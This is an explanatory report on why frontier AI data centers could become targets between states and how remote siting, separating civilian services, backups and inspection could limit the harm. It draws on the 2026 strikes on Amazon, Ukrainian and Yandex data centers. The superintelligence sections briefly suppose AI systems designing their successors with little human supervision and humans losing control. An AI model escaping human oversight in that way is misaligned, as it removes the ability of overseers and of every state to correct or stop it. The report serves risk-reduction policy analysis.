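# Locating frontier AI data centers away from cities, and other ways to reduce the risk of an AI-related crisis

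## Why data centers could cause a crisis between states

A frontier data center has enough specialized computer chips to train or run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies build these sites to develop and sell AI, but since 2025 several security researchers have warned that a state might sabotage or even bomb a rival's data center because it fears what the rival is developing there. An AI-related crisis is a confrontation in which such a fear, an attack on AI infrastructure, or an act by an AI system brings states close to war.

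Researchers have proposed ways to make such a crisis less likely or less deadly. States and companies could build the largest data centers far from cities and keep them apart from services that civilians depend on. They could restrict uses of AI that might escalate a conflict, and they could let rivals inspect data centers without learning their secrets. The case for each measure depends on why a rival would consider a data center worth attacking.

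### What a frontier data center holds

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and building permits, counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. "Neighboring" generally means less than 10 km apart. The buildings contain racks of processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. "Compute" usually means either the capacity of these chips or the amount of calculation done on them.

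An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Computer chips run the model on a passage of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, which is one reason to put them at a single site.

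Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, without changing its weights. One copy of a model needs only a small fraction of the chips used to train it, so a large site can run many copies at once, whether to serve customers or to do research.

Weights and chips matter to a rival for different reasons. A spy who copies the weights file has the finished model without paying for its training, and the owner may never notice. Bombing the building does not destroy a model if its owner keeps another copy elsewhere. Chips are hard to steal in bulk, slow to replace and easy to find, and a state that loses them can neither train its next model nor run many copies of the current one. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that treats AI as an instrument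 of national power. Because AI capability depends on data centers that have fixed addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts, an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" it.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. In May 2026, the record for computing power at a single site was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI processor). Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

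Construction on this scale is hard to hide. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph the whole process. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing, because one site can run many workloads at once for different users, and a photograph of its cooling equipment does not show whether the chips are running a chatbot or training a new model.

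### Fear of domination and fear of lost control

The best-known argument that a frontier AI data center could bring states into conflict comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may come to dominate every other state, and that if the state loses control, the AI itself may threaten every state. Either outcome would be bad for a rival, so the rival has a motive to stop the project before either can happen.

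Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the first of these fears in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Promises of peaceful use would not be enough to reassure rivals. In their example, American assurances would not reassure Russia.

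Both fears are strongest about what they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research where AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. It could turn a short lead into an unbeatable one, and it is also when humans would be most likely to lose control. It would take a great deal of compute, both to run the AI researchers and to train the systems they design, so a worried rival would look first at the largest data centers.

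Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could widen a gap of months very quickly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises a broader doubt. It concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence at a bearable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

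This is a good reason to think that a rival would be wrong to attack, but a weaker reason to think that none would. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, traces the danger of an all-out race to states' expectation that the winner will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Leaders who expect this may act on it whether or not it is true.

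The evidence that governments hold this view is patchy. CNAS, which is outside government, advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The summary of its report recommends a rehearsal, not an attack. In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times nonetheless interpreted the report as opening the way to war between nuclear powers, and compared talk of striking civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

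China's fear of losing control of AI is easier to document than its fear of domination. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautions that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The post also gives the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, Beijing may for now see less reason to sabotage an American project than assumed in the 2025 argument, though such views can change fast.

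### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states in this position to disable threatening projects, and expect this threat to deter anyone from starting one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

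Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Acting early requires the attacker to judge what a rival is computing and how close it is to success, and that judgment may be wrong. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the risk is real, but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, with or without a doctrine of deterrence.

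MAIM is partly a forecast that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because they can carry it out. The data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. MAIM is also a proposal to bring some order to those threats. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they do not advocate attacks. Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government is disputed.

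### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to most severe, so that each side can tell how far a confrontation has gone. The one in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five main rungs.

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is, and may copy the weights. They change nothing at the target. States spy on each other constantly in peacetime, so this rung crosses hardly any threshold.
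2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example so that the finished model performs worse than it should. The attacker has gone from watching to interfering. Training can go wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim may not know that an attack took place, and a victim who does find out may not know who did it.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts the data center, or the power and cooling it needs, in a way that everyone can see. This act gives up concealment. The victim's government now has to answer in front of its own public, and people outside the project may suffer if they share its electricity.
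4. Kinetic attack. Missiles, drones or bombs destroy equipment and may kill people. The threshold here is physical force on another state's territory, which governments have long treated as a possible cause of war.
5. Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens or strikes things that have nothing to do with AI. From here the dispute joins the older ladders of conventional and nuclear war.

The biggest escalation is from cyberattacks to physical attacks. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, the CNAS report's lead author, writes that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while kinetic attacks "carry the most escalation risk". Hendrycks and colleagues also treat kinetic attacks as a last resort. Data centers have already been physically attacked for other reasons, as when Iran targeted two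 Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

Better computer security could make that step more tempting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a project that a rival government can hack is also easier for criminals to rob.

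### The measures proposed to keep a standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep such a standoff from turning into a war. Some would make a crisis less likely, while others would limit how many people it kills or how far it spreads.

| Measure | How it would work | What it aims to change |
|---|---|---|
| A clear escalation ladder | States tell each other which acts would bring which response | Likelihood, since rivals misread fewer acts; spread, since a limited attack looks limited |
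| Remote siting | Large AI data centers stand far from cities | Death toll of a physical attack |
| Telling dangerous projects from ordinary services | States give each other enough information to recognize a data center that only serves customers | Likelihood of an attack by mistake |
| AI-assisted inspection | An AI system examines confidential material on site and releases only a limited verdict | Likelihood, since a state can check a suspicion without acting on it; spread, since a state that does act knows which project to disable |
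| A joint off-switch | States share a means of halting a dangerous project | Likelihood of a resort to force; spread |

The ladder is unfinished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions which options to add to it, how countries could communicate their ladders to each other, what de-escalation would look like and which emergency channels would help. It is also unsettled how clear a ladder should be. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines (the acts that would provoke sabotage) but think some vagueness is useful. They cite American warnings of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, which do not specify how destructive the attack would have to be. That vagueness may restrain a cautious rival, but it also allows the misreading that a clear ladder should prevent.

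Remote siting is the only measure in the table that helps after the others have failed. It matters mainly from the fourth rung upward, since hackers can reach a remote data center as easily as an urban one. The three-sentence passage proposing it cites the nuclear superpowers' practice of putting missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers, a principle known as city avoidance. By analogy, it recommends "placing large AI datacenters in remote areas" so that an attack would "not put cities into the crossfire".

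The idea has since received little attention from its authors. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, lists building away from cities as one of the requirements of a stable regime, but Hendrycks and Khoja leave it out when they restate the proposals in September 2025. The original passage gives no minimum distance from cities and no estimate of what the distance would cost. It also has no rule for existing data centers near people, so a government following the advice would have to decide whether to move them, change what they run or leave them as they are.

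## Keeping frontier training apart from services people depend on

A government can change what runs in a data center without moving the building. If a data center trains a frontier model and also processes payments or stores medical records, an attack on the AI project would also cut people off from their money or records. Running those services elsewhere would keep them available even if an attack destroyed the project's chips.

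Several states attacked data centers in 2026, so there is now evidence of how much harm such a strike causes. The attacks are weaker evidence of why a frightened rival would strike a data center, because they took place in wars that had begun for other reasons.

### The attacks of 2026

Before dawn on March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organizations. An article from Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, describes fires, power outages and further damage during the firefighting. A drone also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something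 nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that data center. Just Security mentions no deaths or injuries at the three sites.

People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites were still not working normally eleven days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes AWS as concluding in September that it could not restore resources and data held only at two of the facilities. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

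Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. According to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, Iran claimed another strike on Amazon in July, saying the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Goldman reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States responded to the Iranian strikes by attacking one of Iran's data centers.

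Russia began a campaign of strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thinks Russia is looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Aaj Tak's *एक-दूसरे का डेटा सेंटर उड़ा रहे रूस और यूक्रेन* reports that Russian forces hit the sites of 14 operators in 12 days. On September 23, drones struck network sites in Kyiv and disrupted the internet for about 100,000 homes.

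An attack on the same day destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. According to Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Two days later, an attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Russian attacks on Kyiv often involve many drones and missiles at once, so a strike on a data center may not have caused all of these casualties. On the night of October 18, a ballistic missile destroyed the Kyiv data center of Datagroup, a telecommunications company. Datagroup said the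 center could not be repaired, but it kept its services running from backup sites.

By then Ukraine had begun striking Russian data centers in return. On October 8, drones hit a Yandex site in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine along with taxi, payment, delivery and cloud services, and the site housed two of the three supercomputers on which it develops AI models. 24sata's *Ukrajinci nanijeli veliku štetu 'ruskom Googleu'* reports that satellite images showed the data center's wing completely burned out.

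The next day drones hit a Yandex center in Kaluga and knocked out several modules. On October 11 they hit a third center, in Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Sasovo and Vladimir stopped operating altogether. The drones hit five of the nine buildings at Vladimir, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. The site housed the third supercomputer, Galushkin, which had 1,088 Nvidia A100 processors. American export controls keep Yandex from replacing them legally. The world's largest sites have the computing power of hundreds of thousands of newer chips.

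Payments, online orders, taxis, email and navigation failed across Russia, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed sessions. Yandex restored most key cloud services within days by using its other data centers. By November 10 it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customer data, and the other 3% was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Full repairs could take up to six months.

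On October 14, drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Aaj Tak reports that it was due to open in 2027 with the country's largest supercomputer. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said its services were running normally. Four days later, Ukraine struck a data center in the St. Petersburg area that serves the social network VKontakte.

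### Harm near the site and harm far away

Building a data center far from cities protects people from blast, fire and smoke at the site, but the loss of its services can still affect people hundreds of kilometers away.

In Russia, most of the reported harm was far from the data centers. The New Indian Express mentions no deaths or injuries at any of the five sites. Sasovo is a town of fewer than 30,000 people. Kaluga and Vladimir are regional capitals with more than 300,000 each, though a city's population does not show how many people live beside its data center. A site even more remote than Sasovo would not have helped the taxi driver who could not contact his passengers, or users in Kazakhstan, where Yandex offers more than 15 services.

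The toll was apparently low partly because the drones carried fairly light loads of explosives. Such drones can still do lasting damage, because fire and water reach equipment that the explosion did not touch. At the Yandex sites, soot may have entered the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). A state that wanted to be sure of destroying a much larger site might use heavy missiles, and then distance from populated areas would matter more.

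Two of the Yandex sites ran everyday cloud services as well as AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the strikes on Yandex stopped taxis and payments. Sberbank's site at Balakovo had no customers yet, and the bank says the strike there did not interrupt any services. If a strike hit a finished site that only trained models, the owner would lose chips and time, but the public would likewise notice little at first. One unfinished building is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a strike could interrupt a service that does not run at the site.

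Most of the reported losses were of money, time and records, but losses could be worse. Kirk Cameron, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, warned in TIME that losing key data centers could harm health care, emergency response and power grids, according to a summary in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* from the Iranian agency Mehr News.

### When the law allows an attack

The law of armed conflict limits what states may attack once they are fighting, whichever side started it. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all. A missile strike on a rival's data center in peacetime would itself start an armed conflict, so the limits on targets would apply to that strike too.

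Those rules divide all objects into military objectives, which a state may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, gives the accepted definition of a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, but customary law binds them to the same test. For data centers, the important words are "use", meaning what armed forces do with the site now, and "purpose", meaning what they will do with it later.

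Suppose one hall of a building stores a bank's records and another runs an AI model that picks out targets in drone footage for an army. According to Just Security, an attacker would have to work through five questions.

1. Does the building contribute to military action? It does, because the model helps the army fight. The bank's records contribute nothing. A contract between the building's owner and the army would not settle the matter, since the building itself has to serve the military.
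2. Would destroying it bring a definite advantage? If the army runs the model only there, the advantage is large. If copies run at several other sites, some advantage remains, but it is small.
3. How sure is the attacker? It has to decide before it fires, and the prevailing view is that a doubtful object counts as civilian. Iranian state television said that the March strikes aimed to "identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy, which gets the order backward.
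4. Is the harm to civilians proportionate? The attacker must expect deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that are not excessive compared with the concrete and direct advantage.
5. Could it do less harm another way? If a cyber operation could cut off the army's access and leave the bank's servers running, the attacker may have to choose that.

States disagree about whether the bank's hall counts at the fourth and fifth steps. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single military objective, so they do not count damage to the bank's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets this body of law, holds that an attacker must count damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian. Under both views, the attacker must consider people inside and nearby.

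The law gives even less weight to the distant losses that dominated in Russia. Inconvenience does not count, so a customer's loss of access to an account matters only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A foreseeable loss of critical medical services would count if it injured patients. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts without physical damage, or whether data is an "object". Under the narrowest reading on both questions, a state could permanently erase a bank's records and count no civilian harm. Civilians therefore cannot rely on an attacker's legal advisers to protect the services they use.

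Opinions on the actual strikes also differ. mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026) quotes Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, who thinks the strikes probably violate the law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the field, tells the same outlet that there could be grounds for an attack if the attacker knows a center stores military intelligence or powers military AI.

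In The Intercept (2026), the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos says a data center is a lawful target if it is "used solely or primarily for military applications", and he includes centers that support the Pentagon's shared cloud program. Just Security sets a lower threshold for military use but requires evidence about the particular building. It finds no public evidence that any military used the Amazon sites in the Gulf, and concludes that the strikes on them were illegal if none did.

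The attackers describe their strikes differently. Mehr News accepts that the military importance of data centers does not make all of them lawful targets, but says Iran's strikes were justified because the sites supported American operations. Sputnik's *Russian Strikes on Data Centers Disrupt NATO Intelligence Support for Ukraine* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes an expert who says that Datagroup's center processed NATO intelligence and ran the AI that analyzed it. mitk.am says Ukraine aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, but it also quotes an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation, who said the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game. That would be retaliation, which is not part of the test for a lawful target.

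A data center that trains commercial AI models and has no military user would be a civilian object under these rules. It keeps that status even if an army now uses a model it trained in the past. A rival's fear of what the next model could do in a war would not be enough to change this, because future military use has to be close to certain, and the Red Cross's commentary rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages. The owner would lose much of this protection by renting spare chips to an army. Some cloud companies already serve both civilian and military users. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that the American military's Maven system runs on AWS and that Ukraine's Delta battlefield system runs on the public cloud.

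### Choosing what to separate

Defenders must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, and Just Security describes three ways to do this with data centers. An army can stay out of civilian sites, as South Korea did by building a Defense Integrated Data Center. When North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. An army can also use a commercial provider but keep its machines physically separate from civilian ones, for example in the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the US Department of Defense. If neither is possible, it can at least avoid sharing a site with banks and health services.

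Frontier training should be treated similarly even when no military is involved, because a rival may still want to destroy it. A plan for separation could start by sorting the work into four groups.

| Work | Who loses if the site burns | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training and a developer's own AI research | Mainly the developer | A campus with no outside customers |
| Military AI and intelligence | The armed forces, plus anyone sharing the building | Government sites or separate military modules |
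| Payments, health records, emergency services, navigation | People across the country and abroad | Several ordinary sites, apart from the first two groups |
| AI services for the public | Customers, more seriously as hospitals and firms come to rely on them | Ordinary sites for essential users; other users could share the training campus |

AI services are hard to classify by how long they can be offline. A chatbot that helps with homework can go offline for a week, but one that routes ambulances can't, and both may use the same model. Sorting these services by customer therefore works better than sorting them by model.

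An inventory has to cover subcontractors and ordinary office systems as well as secret projects. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive American government work in the United States, but that contractors' data and other non-operational data could still have been in the Gulf facilities.

### Rack, building or campus

The cheapest way to separate frontier training from these services is to put them on different racks in the same hall. This can stop hackers who breach one customer's systems from reaching another's files, and it may make inspection simpler. It offers little protection against a missile, because the racks share a roof, a power supply, cooling and sprinklers, and fire can spread between them. According to Just Security, a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server without affecting the others in the same building. Under the American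 and Israeli interpretation of the law, the whole building would also be a single target.

Separate buildings on one campus are better if each has its own power and cooling, but one attack can still disable several of them. At Vladimir, Ukrainian drones hit five of the nine buildings and put both data sections out of operation. The law is also less clear for a shared campus, because states disagree about how to treat civilian buildings inside a larger military area. A drone that lands outside a site can still damage it, as probably happened at the AWS site in Bahrain.

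Only a separate campus removes most of these shared risks. It should also have its own substation and network links, or an attack on the frontier site's power supply could cut power to a hospital database nearby. A company with a mixed site today should usually move the civilian services out, because copying a database to another city is much easier than moving tens of thousands of AI chips with their power and cooling.

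### Backups that survive several strikes

Keeping frontier training separate from essential services doesn't fully protect civilian data centers from attack. Russia struck Ukrainian data centers partly to cause disruption, so essential services need to be able to keep running even if they lose data centers that have nothing to do with AI.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but then lost two and part of a third in four days. In a simplified example, a company has six equal sites, and any site can do any other's work. To survive the loss of one, the other five must be able to carry the full load, so each site can normally run at up to 83% of capacity (five sixths). Surviving the loss of three lowers that limit to 50%. For the extra safety, the company pays for many machines that sit idle in peacetime.

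Similar reasoning applies to copies of data. There are 20 ways to lose three sites out of six. If a record is stored at two of the sites, both copies are lost in 4 of those 20 cases, or 20%. With copies at three sites the figure is 5%, and with four it is zero. However, an attacker does not choose at random and may target the sites that hold the most data. A copy in another country may be safer than a fourth copy in the same country.

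MiroHost's reserved capacity abroad is the best example from 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on AWS, so operators can move a service to another data center or country. Russia requires companies to store data within the country, but Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, expects many Russian companies to look for capacity in Europe after the strikes.

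To keep a service running, a backup needs working software, enough computers to run it and a way for users to log in, as well as a copy of the data. In Kazakhstan, local servers holding citizens' personal data kept working throughout the Yandex outages, but 24sata reports that key parts of the platform still depended on central infrastructure abroad. The operator also has to rehearse switching to the backup with several sites down at once. Storing records abroad exposes them to a foreign government's courts and spies. Encryption reduces this risk if the keys are kept elsewhere, though the keys then need backups too.

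### Showing a rival that the separation is real

An owner may want a rival to know that a frontier campus hosts no civilian services, so that nobody expects an attack on it to shut down hospitals. Outsiders can partly check this from a distance. The internet company Cloudflare recorded a sharp drop in traffic from Yandex's networks during the October outages, according to Centrum.cz. The operator could produce similar evidence without a war by cutting the campus off from the internet for an agreed period, say 48 hours, while the rival watched whether payments, health portals and navigation kept working.

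A campus could pass the test while still hosting some payment systems, provided that their backups took over. This would limit harm nearly as well as full separation. The test has to run long enough to expose tasks that run only once a day, and the operator should not be allowed to schedule it for a quiet weekend.

Military work is much harder to rule out. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at the University of California, points out in iDNES.cz that data centers carry no label to show they hold military data. An army's model might use little internet traffic, and nobody outside would notice if it stopped for two days. Contracts and customer lists help, but an owner can leave entries out. Stronger proof requires instruments or inspectors at the site.

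It is safer for the owner to declare which services a frontier campus does not host without revealing where those services run. A full map of where a country's payment and health record systems run would help an enemy disrupt them.

### Problems with separation

Whether a data center does training or inference is a poor guide to how much a rival will fear it. If the main worry is fully autonomous AI research, a large site that only does inference could look as threatening as one that trains new models. A developer could switch a site from serving customers to doing research overnight, without moving any chips. Training and services can also share the same machines. Yandex's supercomputers, which were reserved for machine learning, ran more than 200,000 jobs a month, including training language models, improving search and running AI services for cloud customers.

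Grouping a developer's own research with training, as in the table above, fixes the definition but doesn't make compliance easier to check. A limit on the number of AI chips at civilian sites would help more, since a small site cannot run a large research effort by itself. But the limit would also restrict ordinary AI services as demand grows, and developers could get around it by linking many small sites together.

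Separation also costs money. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips to serve customers at the busiest hour of the day but only 60,000 on average. At a mixed site, an average of 40,000 chips are free for research. If research must run elsewhere, the company needs about 40,000 more chips to do the same amount, while the spare chips at the customer site sit idle for much of the night. Armies face a similar choice. Israel argues that large technology companies give it storage and advanced processors that state-owned data centers could not provide.

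A separate site may also be easier to single out as a target. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, warns that planners will need to protect a few dozen "megacampuses" if much of the economy comes to depend on them. Moving civilian services out of such a campus removes one reason for an attacker to hesitate. Some owners might prefer to keep hospital records beside a frontier model in the hope of deterring a rival's attack.

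That hope depends on the rival. An attacker that follows the Red Cross's reading would have to count damage to the hospital's servers, while one that follows the American and Israeli reading would not. An attacker that wants disruption would see that damage as a benefit. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls Yandex's data centers "an excellent target" because so much of Russian life depends on a few of them. Civilian use did not protect those data centers. A rival that only wanted to stop an AI project might be more reluctant to cause such damage, but we cannot tell from the 2026 attacks whether it would be.

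An owner can reduce the danger by first moving essential services off a frontier campus, then rehearsing the loss of the campus, and only then telling a rival what the site is for. Announcing the campus earlier would draw attention to it while civilian customers still depend on it.

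## Choosing a site far from people

Once a campus does only frontier work, a strike on it mainly endangers the people who work there, live nearby or depend on the same power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "remote areas" for large AI data centers, but that phrase is too vague for an official deciding on a building permit, who needs something to measure and a limit to compare it with.

### Three ways to measure remoteness

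The easiest way to measure a site's remoteness is to read the distance to the nearest town off a map. This measure ignores people who live outside towns, and it doesn't account for a town's size. A site 2 km from a village of 300 people would score worse than one 6 km from a city of 600,000.

Counting the residents within three fixed distances of a site avoids both problems. In an attack, people within 1 km could be hurt by the explosion, the fire or a missile that narrowly misses. Within 5 km, the main dangers are smoke and the wreckage of missiles that air defenses have shot down. A 30 km circle adds a margin for a much larger attack. These distances are round numbers and do not come from a model of casualties.

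The third measure is the number of people who depend on the same power plant or substation as the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues put strikes on a data center's power plant on the same rung of their escalation ladder as strikes on the data center itself. Epoch AI adds about 20% to the electricity used for computing at Amazon's sites to account for cooling and other equipment, so New Carlisle could need roughly 1,240 megawatts. If a 2,000-megawatt plant supplied a site like this, the other 760 megawatts would be nearly as much as San Diego uses on average. Grids keep some capacity in reserve, so losing the plant might not black out a whole city, but a grid engineer would have to check.

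A rural data center that shares a power plant could therefore endanger more people than an urban one with its own generators. The plant may also be far from the data center and close to a city. If the plant is nuclear, an attack that damaged the reactor could spread radioactive material over the surrounding area. Amazon already has a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

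### Missile silos

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the placement of US nuclear missiles as a precedent, but sparing cities was only part of the reason for it. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* gives three main reasons for putting 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the middle of the United States. The route over the North Pole to the Soviet Union was short, there would be more warning of a submarine attack far from the coast, and fewer people lived nearby. According to the National Park Service, the Air Force first considered sites as far south as Georgia and Texas, but went north when early missiles fell short of their intended range.

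Practical needs largely determined where the silos went within the region. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of the South Dakota sites, describes how the Air Force kept the silos near an existing base that could service them. The Air Force spread 150 silos and 15 control centers over about 13,500 square miles, an average of about 82 square miles per facility. The facilities had to be far enough apart for one to survive a ten-megaton explosion at the next.

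That spacing does not transfer to a frontier data center, which concentrates its value in one place. But the Air Force also bought permanent easements, which are limited rights over someone else's land, to restrict building around each silo. A data center owner could do the same to stop a new suburb from growing up to the fence.

### Dispersing factories in the 1950s

After the first Soviet atomic test, the United States tried to move factories out of likely target areas. Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) applied mainly to new and expanding industries, because breaking up established industrial centers could have made "the remedy become worse than the ill". Congress had just rejected an attempt to force dispersal, according to Time's *National Affairs Spread Out*. Truman instead gave companies that built in approved places better access to tax breaks, scarce materials,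 emergency loans and defense contracts.

The historian Peter Galison, in *War against the Center*, explains how a community worked out where the approved places were.

1. Officials marked the important factories on a map and moved a transparent four-mile circle over it, looking for positions where the circle held 16,000 workers.
2. They did the same with census figures, looking for circles that held 200,000 residents.
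3. They joined the centers of the circles to outline a likely target zone.
4. They drew a second line ten miles outside the zone. New defense plants belonged beyond it.

Local officials could apply this siting rule with a map and a census table. By late 1955 the government had approved 58 of these surveys, and projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax breaks. It is hard to tell how many of these projects would have left the cities anyway, since companies and families were already moving to the suburbs. The policy faded. Ptak (2015), a bookseller who writes about old documents, quotes a finding of "no active program of dispersion" from a congressional hearing on civil defense for 1960.

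The policy's numbers are out of date. Planners chose ten miles with atomic bombs in mind, and within a few years hydrogen bombs could destroy a much larger area. The population threshold suited the crowded cities of the time. Memphis today averages about 2,150 people per square mile, so a circle four miles in radius would hold only about 108,000 people, and most of the city would not count as densely populated. The policy also had a different purpose, which was to keep factories producing through a war, and planners expected workers to move out with the factories.

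The incentives transfer better. A government could reserve tax breaks, fast permits or its own AI contracts for frontier sites that meet a population rule, without banning other sites.

### Reactor siting

American siting rules for nuclear reactors are the closest model for a data center rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reactor Site Criteria* (2013) defines two zones and a distance.

- The exclusion area surrounds the reactor. The operator controls everything that happens there and can remove people. Normally nobody lives in it.
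- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. It has few enough residents that the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter them in time.
- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the edge of the nearest dense settlement of more than about 25,000 people.

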